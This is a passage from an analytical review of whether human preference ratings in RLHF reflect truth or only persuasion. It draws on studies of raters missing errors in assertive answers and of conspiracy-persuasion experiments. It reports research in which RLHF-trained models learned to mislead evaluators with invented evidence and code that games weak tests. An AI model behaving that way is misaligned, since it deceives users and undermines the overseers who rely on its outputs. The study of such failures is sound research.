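Under these wordings, raters don't report what they believed before and after reading, so their ratings don't measure attitude change. Several of the wordings allow a rater to choose a response because it convinced her.

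### When guidelines leave the criterion open

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, argue that many annotation protocols don't fully specify the criteria for judging responses. Researchers who recruit experts often think they shouldn't tell the experts what to consider. The reward model then has to learn the experts' criteria from their choices, and it also learns any shortcuts they took.

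Hou and colleagues tried to recover some of those criteria from two collections of answers to scientific questions. They used a regression to estimate how the chance of choosing a response changed with its citations, length and content. In the larger collection, with 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers, a one-standard-deviation increase in how widely a response spread its citations across sources raised its chance of being chosen by 1.8 percentage points. Having more citations in total lowered that chance by 3.5 points.

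In the smaller collection, 169 comparisons by 31 annotators with PhD-level expertise, citations had effects in the same directions as in the larger one. But greater length was associated with a 21.4-point increase in a response's chance of winning, while in the larger collection length had no detectable effect. The researchers suggest that the difference comes from the annotators, the data collection methods and the responses compared. These are correlations, and longer answers may have won because they contained something the regression missed. But a reward model trained on the smaller collection could learn to favour length, and one trained on the larger might not, without anyone having decided whether length should count.

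The preferences in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* showed a similar pattern. In a model fitted to people's choices, the two strongest predictors that an answer would be preferred were more headings and greater length. Both predicted choices better than the relevance of the stored information to the query, even though the instructions had drawn attention to how the answers used that information. The choices alone don't show whether participants liked headings for their own sake or whether the answers with headings were better organised.

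An open criterion also causes trouble when raters interpret it differently. Suppose 100 raters compare two answers about the driving charge, with instructions only to choose the better one. Seventy take this to mean the answer that would serve the user, and all of them choose A. The other thirty take it to mean the answer that convinced them, and all of them choose B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the scores that fit these choices best satisfy

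σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 0.7, so r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

The reward model learns a moderate preference for A. It would learn the same gap if all 100 raters had judged what would serve the user and 30 had disagreed with the rest. A thousand more raters from the same population would make the estimated gap of 0.85 more precise, but would not show whether raters had disagreed about the answers or interpreted the instructions differently. If the next group of raters divided evenly between the two interpretations, the gap would fall to zero, although nobody's opinion of either answer had changed.

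Developers can narrow the range of interpretations by choosing their raters. For InstructGPT, OpenAI tested candidate raters partly on how often their rankings of "overall quality" matched those of its researchers, with a soft cutoff of 75%. It also gave contractors feedback during the project. Some of the criterion therefore came from the researchers' judgement rather than the written instructions. High agreement among raters chosen this way shows that they interpret quality much as the researchers do, but it doesn't show whose standpoint they judge from.

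Hou and colleagues recommend clearer rubrics for judging citations, and tools that show annotators the relevant passages in the sources. But a list of criteria may not be enough. In the same study, they told four language models to consider relevance, accuracy, clarity and the appropriate use of citations, then pick the response that best addressed the user's question. They didn't tell the models how to weigh these criteria. On the larger collection, a one-standard-deviation increase in the number of citations lowered one model's chance of choosing a response by 12.8 points and another's by 2.1, and had no significant effect on the other two.

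*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* supports the same conclusion. Giving GPT-5.2 explicit criteria raised its accuracy at predicting users' choices only from 58.1% to 59.6%. A model that learned from users' choices how much weight to give each feature reached 72.8%.

Researchers can also ask raters for their reasons. In the dataset Meta's team released, 44% of the annotations include a written explanation of the choice. An explanation could show whether a rater chose an answer because they thought it would help the user or because they agreed with it, although people don't always know why they prefer something.

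There is a reasonable case for leaving the criterion open when the rater is the user. If a developer wants to know which answer a user would prefer to her own question, telling her to value brevity or citations would replace her preference with the developer's. Any reason she has is relevant, even that she likes headings. The case is much weaker when she is choosing for a stranger. She might then reward headings in an answer for the van driver, who may be reading it on his phone between deliveries and has no say in the label.

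## Can an annotator judge for a user without first being persuaded?

An annotator can often judge for a user without being persuaded herself. For example, she can oppose a driving charge and still judge that a speech in favour of it does what the user asked. But when the annotation guidelines include truth as a criterion, she has to decide whether an answer's claims are true, and if she can't check them, she has to rely on what she believes. An answer that persuades her then gets a better label, even though she is judging only for the user.

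The belief that affects a rating can be narrower than the ones persuasion experiments measure. A rater who comes to believe an answer's traffic figure may rate the answer higher even if her attitude to the charge doesn't change.

### How belief enters the score

Suppose the van driver asks whether he would have to pay, and an answer tells him that vans like his are exempt. If he relies on this claim, he gains an amount G if it is true and loses an amount L if it is false. The rater's credence, p, is the probability she gives to the claim being true. If she cares only about the driver, she will score the answer by his expected gain:

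score = pG − (1 − p)L

Let G = 1 and L = 3, because the fines would cost him more than the information would save him. A rater with no idea whether the exemption exists has p = 0.5, so her score is 0.5 − 1.5 = −1. If the answer makes the same claim in fluent, confident prose that raises p to 0.8, her score becomes 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2. The driver's needs and the city's rules are the same in both cases.

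An alternative answer that only tells the driver to ask the council gets a score of 0. The rater prefers it when p is 0.5 and prefers the exemption answer when p is 0.8. Her choice switches at p = L / (G + L) = 0.75.

The score rises by G + L for each unit of credence, so increasing p by 0.1 adds 0.4 here. If the fines were three times as large (L = 9), the rater would need a credence above 0.9 to choose the exemption answer, but each 0.1 of credence would add a full point. With higher stakes, a careful rater needs more confidence to choose that answer, and her score is also more sensitive to anything that changes her belief.

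If an answer quotes the council's rules correctly, a rater ought to become more confident in it, and her label improves when she does. Prose is a problem when it raises her confidence by the same amount whether the claim is true or false. If half of such claims are true, users who rely on them lose 1 unit on average, while raters still score the answers at +0.2. Training on those labels favours the prose that misled the raters.

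Persuasive wording also makes the driver more likely to rely on the claim. If he relies on it with probability q, and the answer is otherwise worth nothing to him, the score becomes q × [pG − (1 − p)L]. For a rater who is nearly sure the claim is false (p = 0.05), the part in brackets is −2.8. Wording that raises q from 0.3 to 0.9 should therefore lower her score from −0.84 to −2.52, because the driver is more likely to be harmed. A rater with p = 0.8 would raise her score for the same wording, from 0.06 to 0.18. OpenAI's evaluators had to mark down outputs that would mislead the user, but a rater who believes the false claim has no reason to do so.

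*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) makes a more general version of this argument. In its model, a person sees only part of what an AI system did, forms a belief about what really happened, and gives feedback based on that belief. Standard RLHF then favours behaviour that looks good to that person, whatever actually happened. In the driver's case, the person sees the text of the answer but not whether the exemption exists.

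### Where the rater's belief matters less

For some requests, such as shortening a letter or arguing one side of a debate, the truth of the conclusion hardly affects the score. Whether the rater believes the facts in the answer still matters, because an invented statistic could embarrass a user who reads it out in a council speech.

Knowledge of the subject protects the rater in a different way. In the example, the prose raised the odds that the claim was true from 1:1 to 4:1. If it also quadrupled the odds for a transport lawyer who started at p = 0.05, she would end at about 0.17, and her score would rise only from −2.8 to −2.3. She would still reject the answer, and in practice she would probably give the prose less weight than a novice would.

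The experiments on policy attitudes offer modest support for this. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew less about the issue beforehand and 5.4 points among those who knew more. These figures compare AI with human persuaders, so they don't show how much prior knowledge reduced the AI's own effect.

Raters can also look things up. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), 475 people from Prolific checked the accuracy of single sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's AI model. They could research online and averaged about 25 ratings an hour. Their ratings matched those of a more reliable group 75.1% of the time.

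A check of roughly that quality would change the label in the driver's case. Suppose the rater's search gives the right verdict three times in four, whether the claim is true or false. A verdict of "false" then divides her odds that the claim is true by three. If the prose had taken those odds to 4:1, they fall to 4:3, a credence of 0.57. Her score for the persuasive answer is then −0.71, so she prefers the answer that sends the driver to the council. Without the persuasive prose, the same search would have taken the score to −2, so the prose still raises the score, but not enough to change her preference.

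This calculation assumes that the rater searches just as hard when a claim sounds right, and that the answer's tone doesn't affect how she reads what she finds.

### Confident wording and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether tone affects raters' judgements of fact. They had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. They used hidden instructions to ask the models to write assertively, as if they knew the subject well, or cautiously, as if they didn't. They used other instructions to vary how complex the language was.

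One group of crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, marked whether each answer contained various kinds of error. The researchers told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also marked a subset of 300 examples for each kind of error themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table leaves out answers in which the model refused the request.

| Hidden instruction | Factual error rate according to crowdworkers | Factual error rate according to the researchers |
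|---|---|---|
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Write assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive answers, where the crowdworkers found the fewest. Crowdworkers marked errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious answers, about a fifth of that rate in ordinary ones and less than a tenth in assertive ones. These fractions are rough because the researchers marked only a subset and had designed the instructions themselves. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, so they had less room for errors.

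A rater may leave an error unmarked without having believed the claim. The crowdworkers earned £0.60 for each pair of answers and a median of just over £13 an hour, or about three minutes a pair. In that time they had to check both answers for seven kinds of error, and some may have skipped the search. But if they skipped it more often for assertive answers, tone would still have affected their labels, and the error would be unmarked just as if they had believed the claim.

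Annotators' overall impression of an answer also seems to affect whether they judge it to be factually correct. In an earlier part of the study, Hosking and colleagues mixed in answers that the same model had written for a different prompt. These answers were off topic but no more likely to be false, and the instructions asked crowdworkers to judge accuracy regardless of the request. Crowdworkers still marked them as factually wrong more often. The researchers suspect that people quickly form an opinion of an answer and then let it guide their more specific judgements.

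A separate group gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5, imagining that they had sent the prompt themselves. Factual errors lowered these scores far less than refusals did. Assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68, though the researchers point out that good answers may simply seem more assertive to people. Because these raters judged as if for themselves, their scores are weaker evidence about judging for somebody else than the error marks are.

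### Training that made wrong answers harder to catch

Hosking and colleagues deliberately made answers sound confident. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked whether training on human approval could make wrong answers more convincing without anyone intending it.

In their main task, a language model read a question about a long passage, chose one of two answers and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with a reward model built either from people's judgements of similar arguments or from general preferences between chatbot answers. In a second task, a model wrote short programs and earned a reward if they passed two simple tests. The researchers chose this reward because the people who would later judge the programs tended to run only two or three simple tests.

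Thirty-five people hired through the freelancing site Upwork then judged the arguments, and 10 students with programming experience judged the programs. The Upwork group could read the passage but had only three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The students had ten minutes and could run the code. Correct judgements paid more than incorrect ones ($3 instead of $1.50 for the passages).

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
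|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely improved. Evaluators seemed to try at least as hard when judging the trained models, since they used the full three minutes on the passages and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. After training, the arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and their invented evidence was more plausible. One evaluator said the statistics in an argument showed that its answer was right, but the model had made them up. The programs became harder to read, which pushed the students to rely on tests that the faulty programs could pass.

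This study comes closer than most to measuring the p in the credence model. Evaluators reported their confidence that an output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and Wen and colleagues counted anything above 50% as approval. But the payments discouraged people from choosing 50%, so the researchers warn against reading the answers as true probabilities.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) challenged the training half of this result. Chandna and colleagues inspected the code and found that it had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models weren't given the passage. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, so it earns its reward by giving answers that sound correct.

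Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the three settings, the passages with general chatbot preferences. They used a newer model, gave it the whole passage and asked it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original setup. When they went back to the shortened passages but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The choice of model or the added reasoning must therefore explain part of the difference.

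Chandna and colleagues published a reply from the original team alongside the critique. In it, the team argued that leaving out the passage was realistic, because people with little time can't check every answer against a long article either. This reasonably describes some rating work. A reward model without the passage, like a rater who can't look anything up, can judge only how plausible the argument is. But a developer can usually give both the model and the reward model more text, and the original paper had presented its setup as ordinary practice.

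The critique weakens the study's findings about human evaluators much less. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the evaluations, and the evaluators did have the passage. Whatever made the arguments convincing, evaluators accepted wrong answers more often from one model than from the other, even though they earned more for being right. The study is therefore better evidence that raters can be fooled in three minutes than that ordinary RLHF will fool them. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and doubt only how much these experiments show about its size.

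### From persuaded participants to raters

AI's ability to change the minds of study participants doesn't necessarily mean it will sway raters, who work under different conditions. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the possibility that AI systems could influence the people who audit them, and one of their findings makes this worry more concrete. When participants discussed policy with a conversation partner, their sense that the partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

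Raters should be at less risk of being persuaded because they may spend only two or three minutes on a pair of answers, while the conversations in the persuasion experiments typically lasted 14 minutes. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations with an AI were much more persuasive than a single line stating which answer was correct. Shorter exposure offers less protection to raters who hold the conversations themselves, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did. Hackenburg and colleagues note that such long exchanges are hard to reproduce outside paid surveys, but raters are also paid.

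A participant in a persuasion experiment hears one side, whereas a rater usually sees two answers. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of research on human feedback, warns that people who see a text alone may not think of better alternatives and may wrongly judge it good. A second answer can supply the alternative. If one answer says the driver is exempt and the other says he isn't, the rater knows that at least one is wrong and has a reason to look it up.

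Comparing two answers can also cancel out some of the effect of prose. If the answers have the same stakes, the difference between their scores in the credence model is (G + L)(p₁ − p₂), so prose that raises both credences equally leaves the difference unchanged. But if one answer is assertive and the other cautious, the prose raises only the assertive answer's credence, which can decide the choice. And if both answers make the same mistake, comparing them won't reveal it. Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers two answers at a time, and they still missed most of the errors in the assertive ones.

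Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the AI to change people's minds. A chatbot answering an ordinary question has no such instruction, which should also lower the risk. Still, an explanation can increase people's reliance on it without being written to persuade. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned above a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, and most also saw an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

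Neutral explanations made people follow the AI's prediction significantly more often than the prediction alone did. Extremely persuasive explanations didn't increase this further, perhaps because their exaggerated language put people off. In an exploratory analysis, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on correct ones. But people's overall accuracy hardly changed in any condition, so relying more on an AI doesn't necessarily make people's judgements worse.

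Participants in the policy experiments had no correct answer to find and nothing to gain by resisting persuasion. Raters may have had training, and a developer can pay them for accuracy. Both should help, but Wen and colleagues' evaluators still accepted many wrong answers after practice and with a bonus for correct judgements. Payment by the task, as in the study by Hosking and colleagues, discourages checking because a rater who checks every claim earns less per hour.

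Raters who can search for sources, and have time to do so, are less likely to be misled than participants who have only the persuader's claims. Lack of time may limit raters more than lack of access. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had the source open, but three minutes is too short to read a passage of several thousand words carefully.

People can learn to distrust a bad adviser if they find out when it was wrong. In an experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants discussed five reasoning questions with an AI assistant for up to five minutes each. The questions had definite answers, and the assistant always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong one with others. When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation, participants came to trust the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without this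 feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, and the one that was always right 38%.

A rater who never finds out whether a claim was true is in the second situation, and she may judge hundreds of answers without learning which kinds of prose mislead her. The 48% may not apply directly to raters, though, because participants weren't allowed outside sources, and in two of the four experiments the last question was the one they had been least sure about.

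A rater's labels shape the model that writes later answers, whereas a participant's reaction in a persuasion experiment normally has no effect on the persuader. If many raters give higher scores to answers with invented statistics, for example, training can make such statistics more common even though no one asked for them. This makes the risk greater than any single experiment would show, even if no rater is especially gullible.

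Persuasion experiments therefore support the weak claim that raters can be persuaded too. They show that AI text can change beliefs largely regardless of its accuracy, and a rater who can't check a claim has to rely on such beliefs. But we can't use how much a 14-minute conversation changes policy attitudes to predict how many labels would change. The studies by Hosking and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues are better guides because they measured raters' errors directly, although both used models now several generations old.

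### Does approval mean less as models become more persuasive?

According to one argument, labels will lose value as models get better at writing, because their wrong answers will sound more like correct ones. Approval is informative about truth only to the extent that raters approve of correct answers more often than wrong ones, and on this argument that gap will close.

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and raters approve 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Then 75% of the approved answers are correct. If more convincing prose leads raters to approve 60% of the wrong answers, only 60% of the approved answers are correct. If it leads them to approve 90% of the wrong answers, the share falls to 50%, the same as among all the model's answers, so approval no longer helps to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

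Better models also tend to be right more often. If 80% of answers were correct and raters still approved of 60% of the wrong ones, about 86% of approved answers would be correct. Users could be better off than before, but the raters would have improved on the original 80% by only six points, and their labels would be less useful for training a model to distinguish the remaining wrong answers from the right ones.

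The argument also depends on persuasiveness growing for false claims as well as true ones. If people responded mainly to good evidence, a more capable model might gain the most persuasiveness when it was right. Jones and colleagues looked for this advantage for true claims and found it only when participants were already very confident of their own answer. In the study by Marusich and colleagues, people followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones, but adding explanations seemed to make them less able to do so.

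The usual reply is that raters don't have to trust an answer, because they can check its claims and compare it with other answers. A developer can also ask several people and take the majority verdict, which raised accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6% in the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues.

That gain is smaller than it would have been if the raters had made their mistakes independently. Five independent raters, each with a 75% chance of being right, would reach the right majority verdict about 90% of the time. Jain and colleagues had an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, so their raters evidently tended to go wrong on the same sentences. This may be because some sentences are hard to verify, or because an answer convinced everyone for the same reason, in which case adding raters would do little to correct the mistakes.

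AI can help raters check answers, depending on what it shows them. Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checker that was right 87.7% of the time, and gave people the 280 sentences it was least confident about. On these, people working alone were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Showing people the search results and quotations the AI found improved their accuracy. Also showing them its reasoning, verdict and confidence led them to rely on it too much, so the risk of undue persuasion moved from the answer to the fact-checker. When people saw only the evidence, the AI and people together were right 91.3% of the time over the whole set.

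Once raters had improved with practice, the evidence no longer helped them, and the forms of assistance that pushed them towards a verdict made them worse at judging. A developer would have to keep testing whether the assistance was still useful.

The reply is strongest for claims like the van exemption, which a rater could check on the council's website in a minute. It is weaker for a claim that a charge would reduce traffic in this city, because she can't look that up and experts may disagree. She can check the studies an answer cites, but she still has to decide how well they apply. If the answer's reasoning convinces her, it may convince the next rater for the same reason, and their agreement would then be weak evidence that the claim is true.

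## When the same people give both measures, do they agree?

In some persuasion experiments, participants state their beliefs before and after a message and also rate the message or the persuader. People who rate a message highly tend to end up closer to its position than people who rate it poorly. But when two messages are compared, the one with the higher rating is often not the one that changes more minds.

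Many of these ratings measure perceived persuasiveness, or how convincing a person finds a message, whether or not it changed anyone's mind. Others measure how strong the arguments seemed or how much the participant felt she had learned. Participants don't judge whether the message would serve somebody else, so their ratings are more like the labels of a rater answering for herself than those of a rater choosing for the van driver.

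### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Only people who answered between 25 and 75 could continue. The researchers then randomly assigned them to talk with an AI that argued either for or against the theory, typically for five to ten minutes. Afterward, participants rated the theory again and evaluated the AI.

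In Study 1, 1,092 people talked to a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed. Its instructions allowed it to invent evidence for either side.

| Measure | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in belief (0–100) | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Participants who moved at least 40 points the AI's way | 7% | 16% |
| Strength of the AI's arguments (1–5) | 4.11 | 3.84 |
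| Information participants had not heard before (1–10) | 6.15 | 5.14 |
| Adversarial (−2) to collaborative (+2) | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Rise in trust in AI (1–7 scale) | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| False claims, as a share of those supporting the AI's side | 26.5% | 11.8% |

The two belief changes were about the same size, and the difference between them could easily be chance. The experiment had no group that discussed a neutral topic, because earlier experiments of this kind had found almost no change in such groups. A small drift in beliefs wouldn't change the results much. If everyone's belief would have risen by one point without any argument, the true effects would be 12.6 points up and 13.1 points down.

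Participants rated the AI more favourably when it argued for the theory than when it debunked it. They found its arguments stronger and its manner less adversarial, and their trust in AI rose more. But the AI was equally persuasive on average in both roles, and it produced more of the very large changes in belief when debunking. Someone judging by the ratings alone would have wrongly expected it to be more persuasive when arguing for the theory.

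Costello and colleagues suggest that participants had chosen theories they already found partly credible, so an AI arguing for the theory affirmed their judgement, while one arguing against it had to challenge them. This fits the adversarial scores well, since someone who tells you that you are wrong can seem like an opponent even when they are polite.

It could also explain the scores for argument strength, if people find arguments stronger when they agree with the conclusion. Average agreement with the theory started at about 55 out of 100. It rose to about 69 among those who heard the case for the theory and fell to about 43 among those who heard the case against, or 57 out of 100 in agreement with the debunking AI. Both AIs moved people by similar amounts, but participants who heard the case for the theory ended up agreeing with their AI more. Ratings that depended on where people finished,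 instead of how far they had moved, would produce this pattern.

Comparing participants who started at 30 with those who started at 70 could test this explanation. If affirmation is responsible, people who leaned against the theory should give the debunking AI the better ratings. Affirmation doesn't obviously explain why participants also reported getting more new information from the AI that argued for the theory. Costello and colleagues suggest that a case for a conspiracy theory may seem more informative because people don't expect to hear one. Participants considered the two AIs about equally biased, so the AI that argued for the theory did not benefit from general goodwill that raised every score.

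The arguments that seemed stronger were less accurate. Participants gave their ratings first. The researchers then told those who had heard the case for the theory that the AI might have misled them, and a second AI corrected the first AI's false claims. That correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. The score of 4.11 therefore comes from people who, like raters working without sources, had not seen the claims checked.

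Study 2 repeated the experiment with 814 people and the ordinary version of GPT-4o. Belief rose by 11.9 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against it, again a similar change in each direction. Participants again rated the AI that argued for the theory higher on argument strength, new information and collaboration. They also trusted it more, but that difference could have been due to chance. One sentence in the paper, about a pooled analysis of all four studies, says the debunking AI was rated higher. This contradicts the abstract and discussion and is probably a mistake, though the later studies could in principle have reversed the result.

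These are comparisons between group averages. Within each group, the participants who moved furthest may still have given the highest ratings.

#### What people would post

In Study 4, Costello and colleagues also measured what participants would say in public. Before and after talking to one of four newer models, 1,272 people wrote a social media post about their theory and said how likely they would be to share it. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 17.1 points when it argued against. But its arguments for the theories increased the share of participants who would post in favour by only 8.8 percentage points, and that increase could be due to chance.

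Across the four models, debunking reduced the share of people who would post in favour of the theory by 23.9 percentage points and increased the share who would post against it by 22.2. One model, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to argue for the theories, which exaggerates the difference between the effects of debunking and promotion. When the researchers counted only conversations in which the AI did as instructed, debunking still shifted posts about three times as much as promotion.

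Changes in belief and changes in what people would share correlated at 0.41 among participants who heard the case for the theory and 0.34 among those who heard the case against. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about content that might be false when others will see it. If so, a person can come to believe a claim and still hesitate to pass it on. Which AI did better therefore depended on the measure. The AI that promoted the theories did better on argument ratings, the two were roughly tied on belief change in the first two studies, and the debunking AI did better on willingness to post.

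### Ratings of AI and human persuaders

In the policy experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, ratings and persuasion usually rose or fell together. Restricting an AI to the debaters' message length and speed made it less persuasive and lowered participants' ratings. Ratings of argument strength and of how much participants had learned each fell by about 11.8 points on a 100-point scale. Ratings of feeling understood fell by 6.8 points and ratings of enjoyment by 6.4.

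However, participants rated the restricted AI as 7.5 points more human, even though it was less persuasive. Whether ratings agree with attitude change can therefore depend on which quality people rate, even within one questionnaire.

The donation experiment raises the question of whether the good rating or the persuasion comes first. Participants answered 14 questions about seven ways their partner might have encouraged them to give, such as helping them plan how to act, building up from a small commitment, and explaining what donations achieve. They rated the AI above the professional canvassers on all 14 questions.

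The researchers had told the AI to use only one of these approaches, giving facts about what donations achieve. Yet its lead was larger on planning (15.0 points) and on building commitment (12.6) than on the facts (10.3). It may have used the other approaches without instructions, or its facts may have helped people plan. But Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the uniformly higher ratings may partly reflect "a general sense of having been convinced". A participant who has decided to donate may rate her partner more highly on every approach.

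If that happens, ratings and persuasion will correlate because persuasion raises the ratings. The correlation would still help a researcher tell whether someone had been persuaded, but it would be less useful for finding out what had persuaded her or whether the conversation was any good.

In the policy experiments, participants' feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones, so it didn't indicate accuracy either.

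### Ratings that fell while attitudes kept moving

Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, studied what happened when people learned that a chatbot had been receiving data about their bodies. They recruited 24 people through a university. Each wore a virtual-reality headset and held four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, which argued against the participant's opinions. In two of the conversations, the model received the participant's heart rate and pupil size, with instructions to infer the participant's state and adapt its tone. Participants first learned of this capability before the third conversation.

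After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness and restated their opinion, both on scales from 1 to 7. During the first two conversations, the average persuasiveness rating was 3.75 when the chatbot had the body data and 2.33 when it didn't. Participants' opinions also moved further towards the chatbot's position when it had the data, by 0.57 points across all four conversations.

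Wei and colleagues estimated that persuasiveness ratings dropped by 1.57 points at the disclosure, but they found no matching change in how far attitudes moved. One interpretation is that people who discover a hidden technique rate the persuader lower without becoming any harder to persuade.

The experiment is too small and too confounded to establish this. The disclosure always came halfway through, because participants could not forget it once told, so the conversations after it also came later and covered different topics. Ratings had been rising slightly before the disclosure, which is evidence against gradual boredom as the cause of the drop, but something else about the second half could have lowered them. With 24 people, the researchers could also have missed a real fall in attitude movement. Their estimate for the body data was uncertain by about half a point in either direction,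 as their estimate for the disclosure probably was too.

One interviewee approved of the chatbot's points without being persuaded by them. The participant said the chatbot had not changed their mind, because their opinion was already very strong, but added, "I actually thought the points it made were quite valid."

*Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) reports a similar mismatch between the tactics that preceded stance changes and those people rated persuasive. Its researchers classified the tactics an AI used in debates with people. When the AI encouraged participants to consider real organisations or sources, 83% changed their stance, the highest rate for any tactic. But participants rated personal stories the most persuasive, with 50% calling them so. When the AI used logical appeals, 50% changed their stance, though only 34% rated the appeals persuasive. This ranking is tentative because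 the researchers focused on participants whose opinions had shifted, who numbered only 73, and did not assign the tactics at random.

### Decades of ratings for campaign messages

Health campaigners had to decide how far to trust ratings long before chatbots existed. A campaign against smoking might have thirty possible advertisements and enough money to broadcast five. Waiting to see which ones make smokers quit would take too long, so campaigners ask people from the intended audience how convincing or effective each advertisement is and broadcast the highest-rated ones.

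The best-known evidence for this practice is *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* (Dillard, Weber and Vail, 2007). It combined 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitude towards what it recommended.

The figure of 0.41 includes a correction for measurement error. Random error in either measure weakens an observed correlation, so researchers estimate what it would be without the error:

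corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the ratings × reliability of the attitude measure)

Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that is not random error. If both measures had a reliability of 0.8, correcting for that error would raise an observed correlation of 0.33 to 0.41. A campaigner has to work with the imperfect ratings, so the correlation she can rely on is lower than the corrected one. Even a correlation of 0.41 means that ratings account for only about 17% of the variation in attitudes.

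The correlation is also with attitude, not attitude change, so a reader who already agreed with an advertisement and calls it excellent will strengthen the correlation even though their attitude didn't change.

Studies that follow people over time come closer to measuring an effect. *Does Perceived Message Effectiveness Predict the Actual Effectiveness of Tobacco Education Messages?* (Noar, Barker and colleagues, 2018) reviewed six of them. People's ratings of anti-smoking messages correlated modestly with their later intentions to quit (0.26) and their later efforts to stop smoking (0.20).

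In the same year, the persuasion researcher Daniel O'Keefe published a review with a much less encouraging result. Across 151 pairs of messages for which researchers had measured both ratings and actual persuasive effects, the higher-rated message was also the more persuasive one in 58% of pairs. Coin tosses would give a figure between about 42% and 58% in 95 out of 100 reviews of that size, so the ratings were barely distinguishable from guessing. O'Keefe also ranked the messages within each of 35 studies by rating and by effect, and the average correlation between the two rankings was about −0.05, practically zero.

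Advertising research has produced a similar figure. In *Predictive validity of evidence-based persuasion principles*, copy testing, in which advertisers try out an advertisement on an audience before running it, identified the more effective of two advertisements 59% of the time. But the study measured effectiveness by whether people remembered the advertisement the next day, which they could do without believing it.

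### How a positive correlation can pick the wrong message

Dillard and colleagues' correlation and O'Keefe's 58% don't contradict each other, because the correlation describes differences between people, while a campaigner has to choose between messages. An invented example with six readers shows how ratings can correlate with attitude change across people without identifying the more persuasive message. Three readers see message A and three see message B. Each rates the message from 1 to 7, and the researcher measures how many points the reader's attitude shifts.

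| Message | Ratings | Average rating | Attitude shifts | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 5, 6 | 5 | 2, 4, 6 | 4 |
| B | 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 4, 6, 8 | 6 |

The numbers are in the same order in each list, so the reader who gave message A a 4 shifted by 2 points. Among the readers of each message, a rating one point higher always goes with a shift two points larger. Across all six readers, the correlation is about 0.45, slightly higher than the one Dillard and colleagues reported. But a campaigner who chooses the message with the higher average rating will choose A, which persuades less.

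The arithmetic shows where the correlation comes from. For each reader, multiply the distance of her rating from the overall average (4.5) by the distance of her shift from the overall average (5), then add up the six products. The total is 5. Differences between readers of the same message contribute +8 to that total, and the difference between the two messages contributes −3. Dividing the total by the combined spread of the ratings and shifts gives the correlation:

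r = (8 − 3) / √(5.5 × 22) = 5 / 11 ≈ 0.45

The positive part is larger than the negative part, so the correlation is positive even though the messages are in the wrong order. With six thousand readers and the same pattern of answers, the correlation would still be 0.45 and the campaigner's choice would still be wrong.

In real data, the two rankings could also match perfectly, and the correlation between people would not show whether they did. To find out, researchers have to compare the average ratings of several messages with their average effects, as O'Keefe did.

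O'Keefe suggests that ratings may differ so consistently between people because they reveal how ready each person already is to change. For example, a smoker who has set a date to quit might find an advertisement convincing, while one who has no intention of stopping finds it stupid. If only the first has quit six months later, the ratings predicted behaviour, even if the advertisement had no effect on either smoker.

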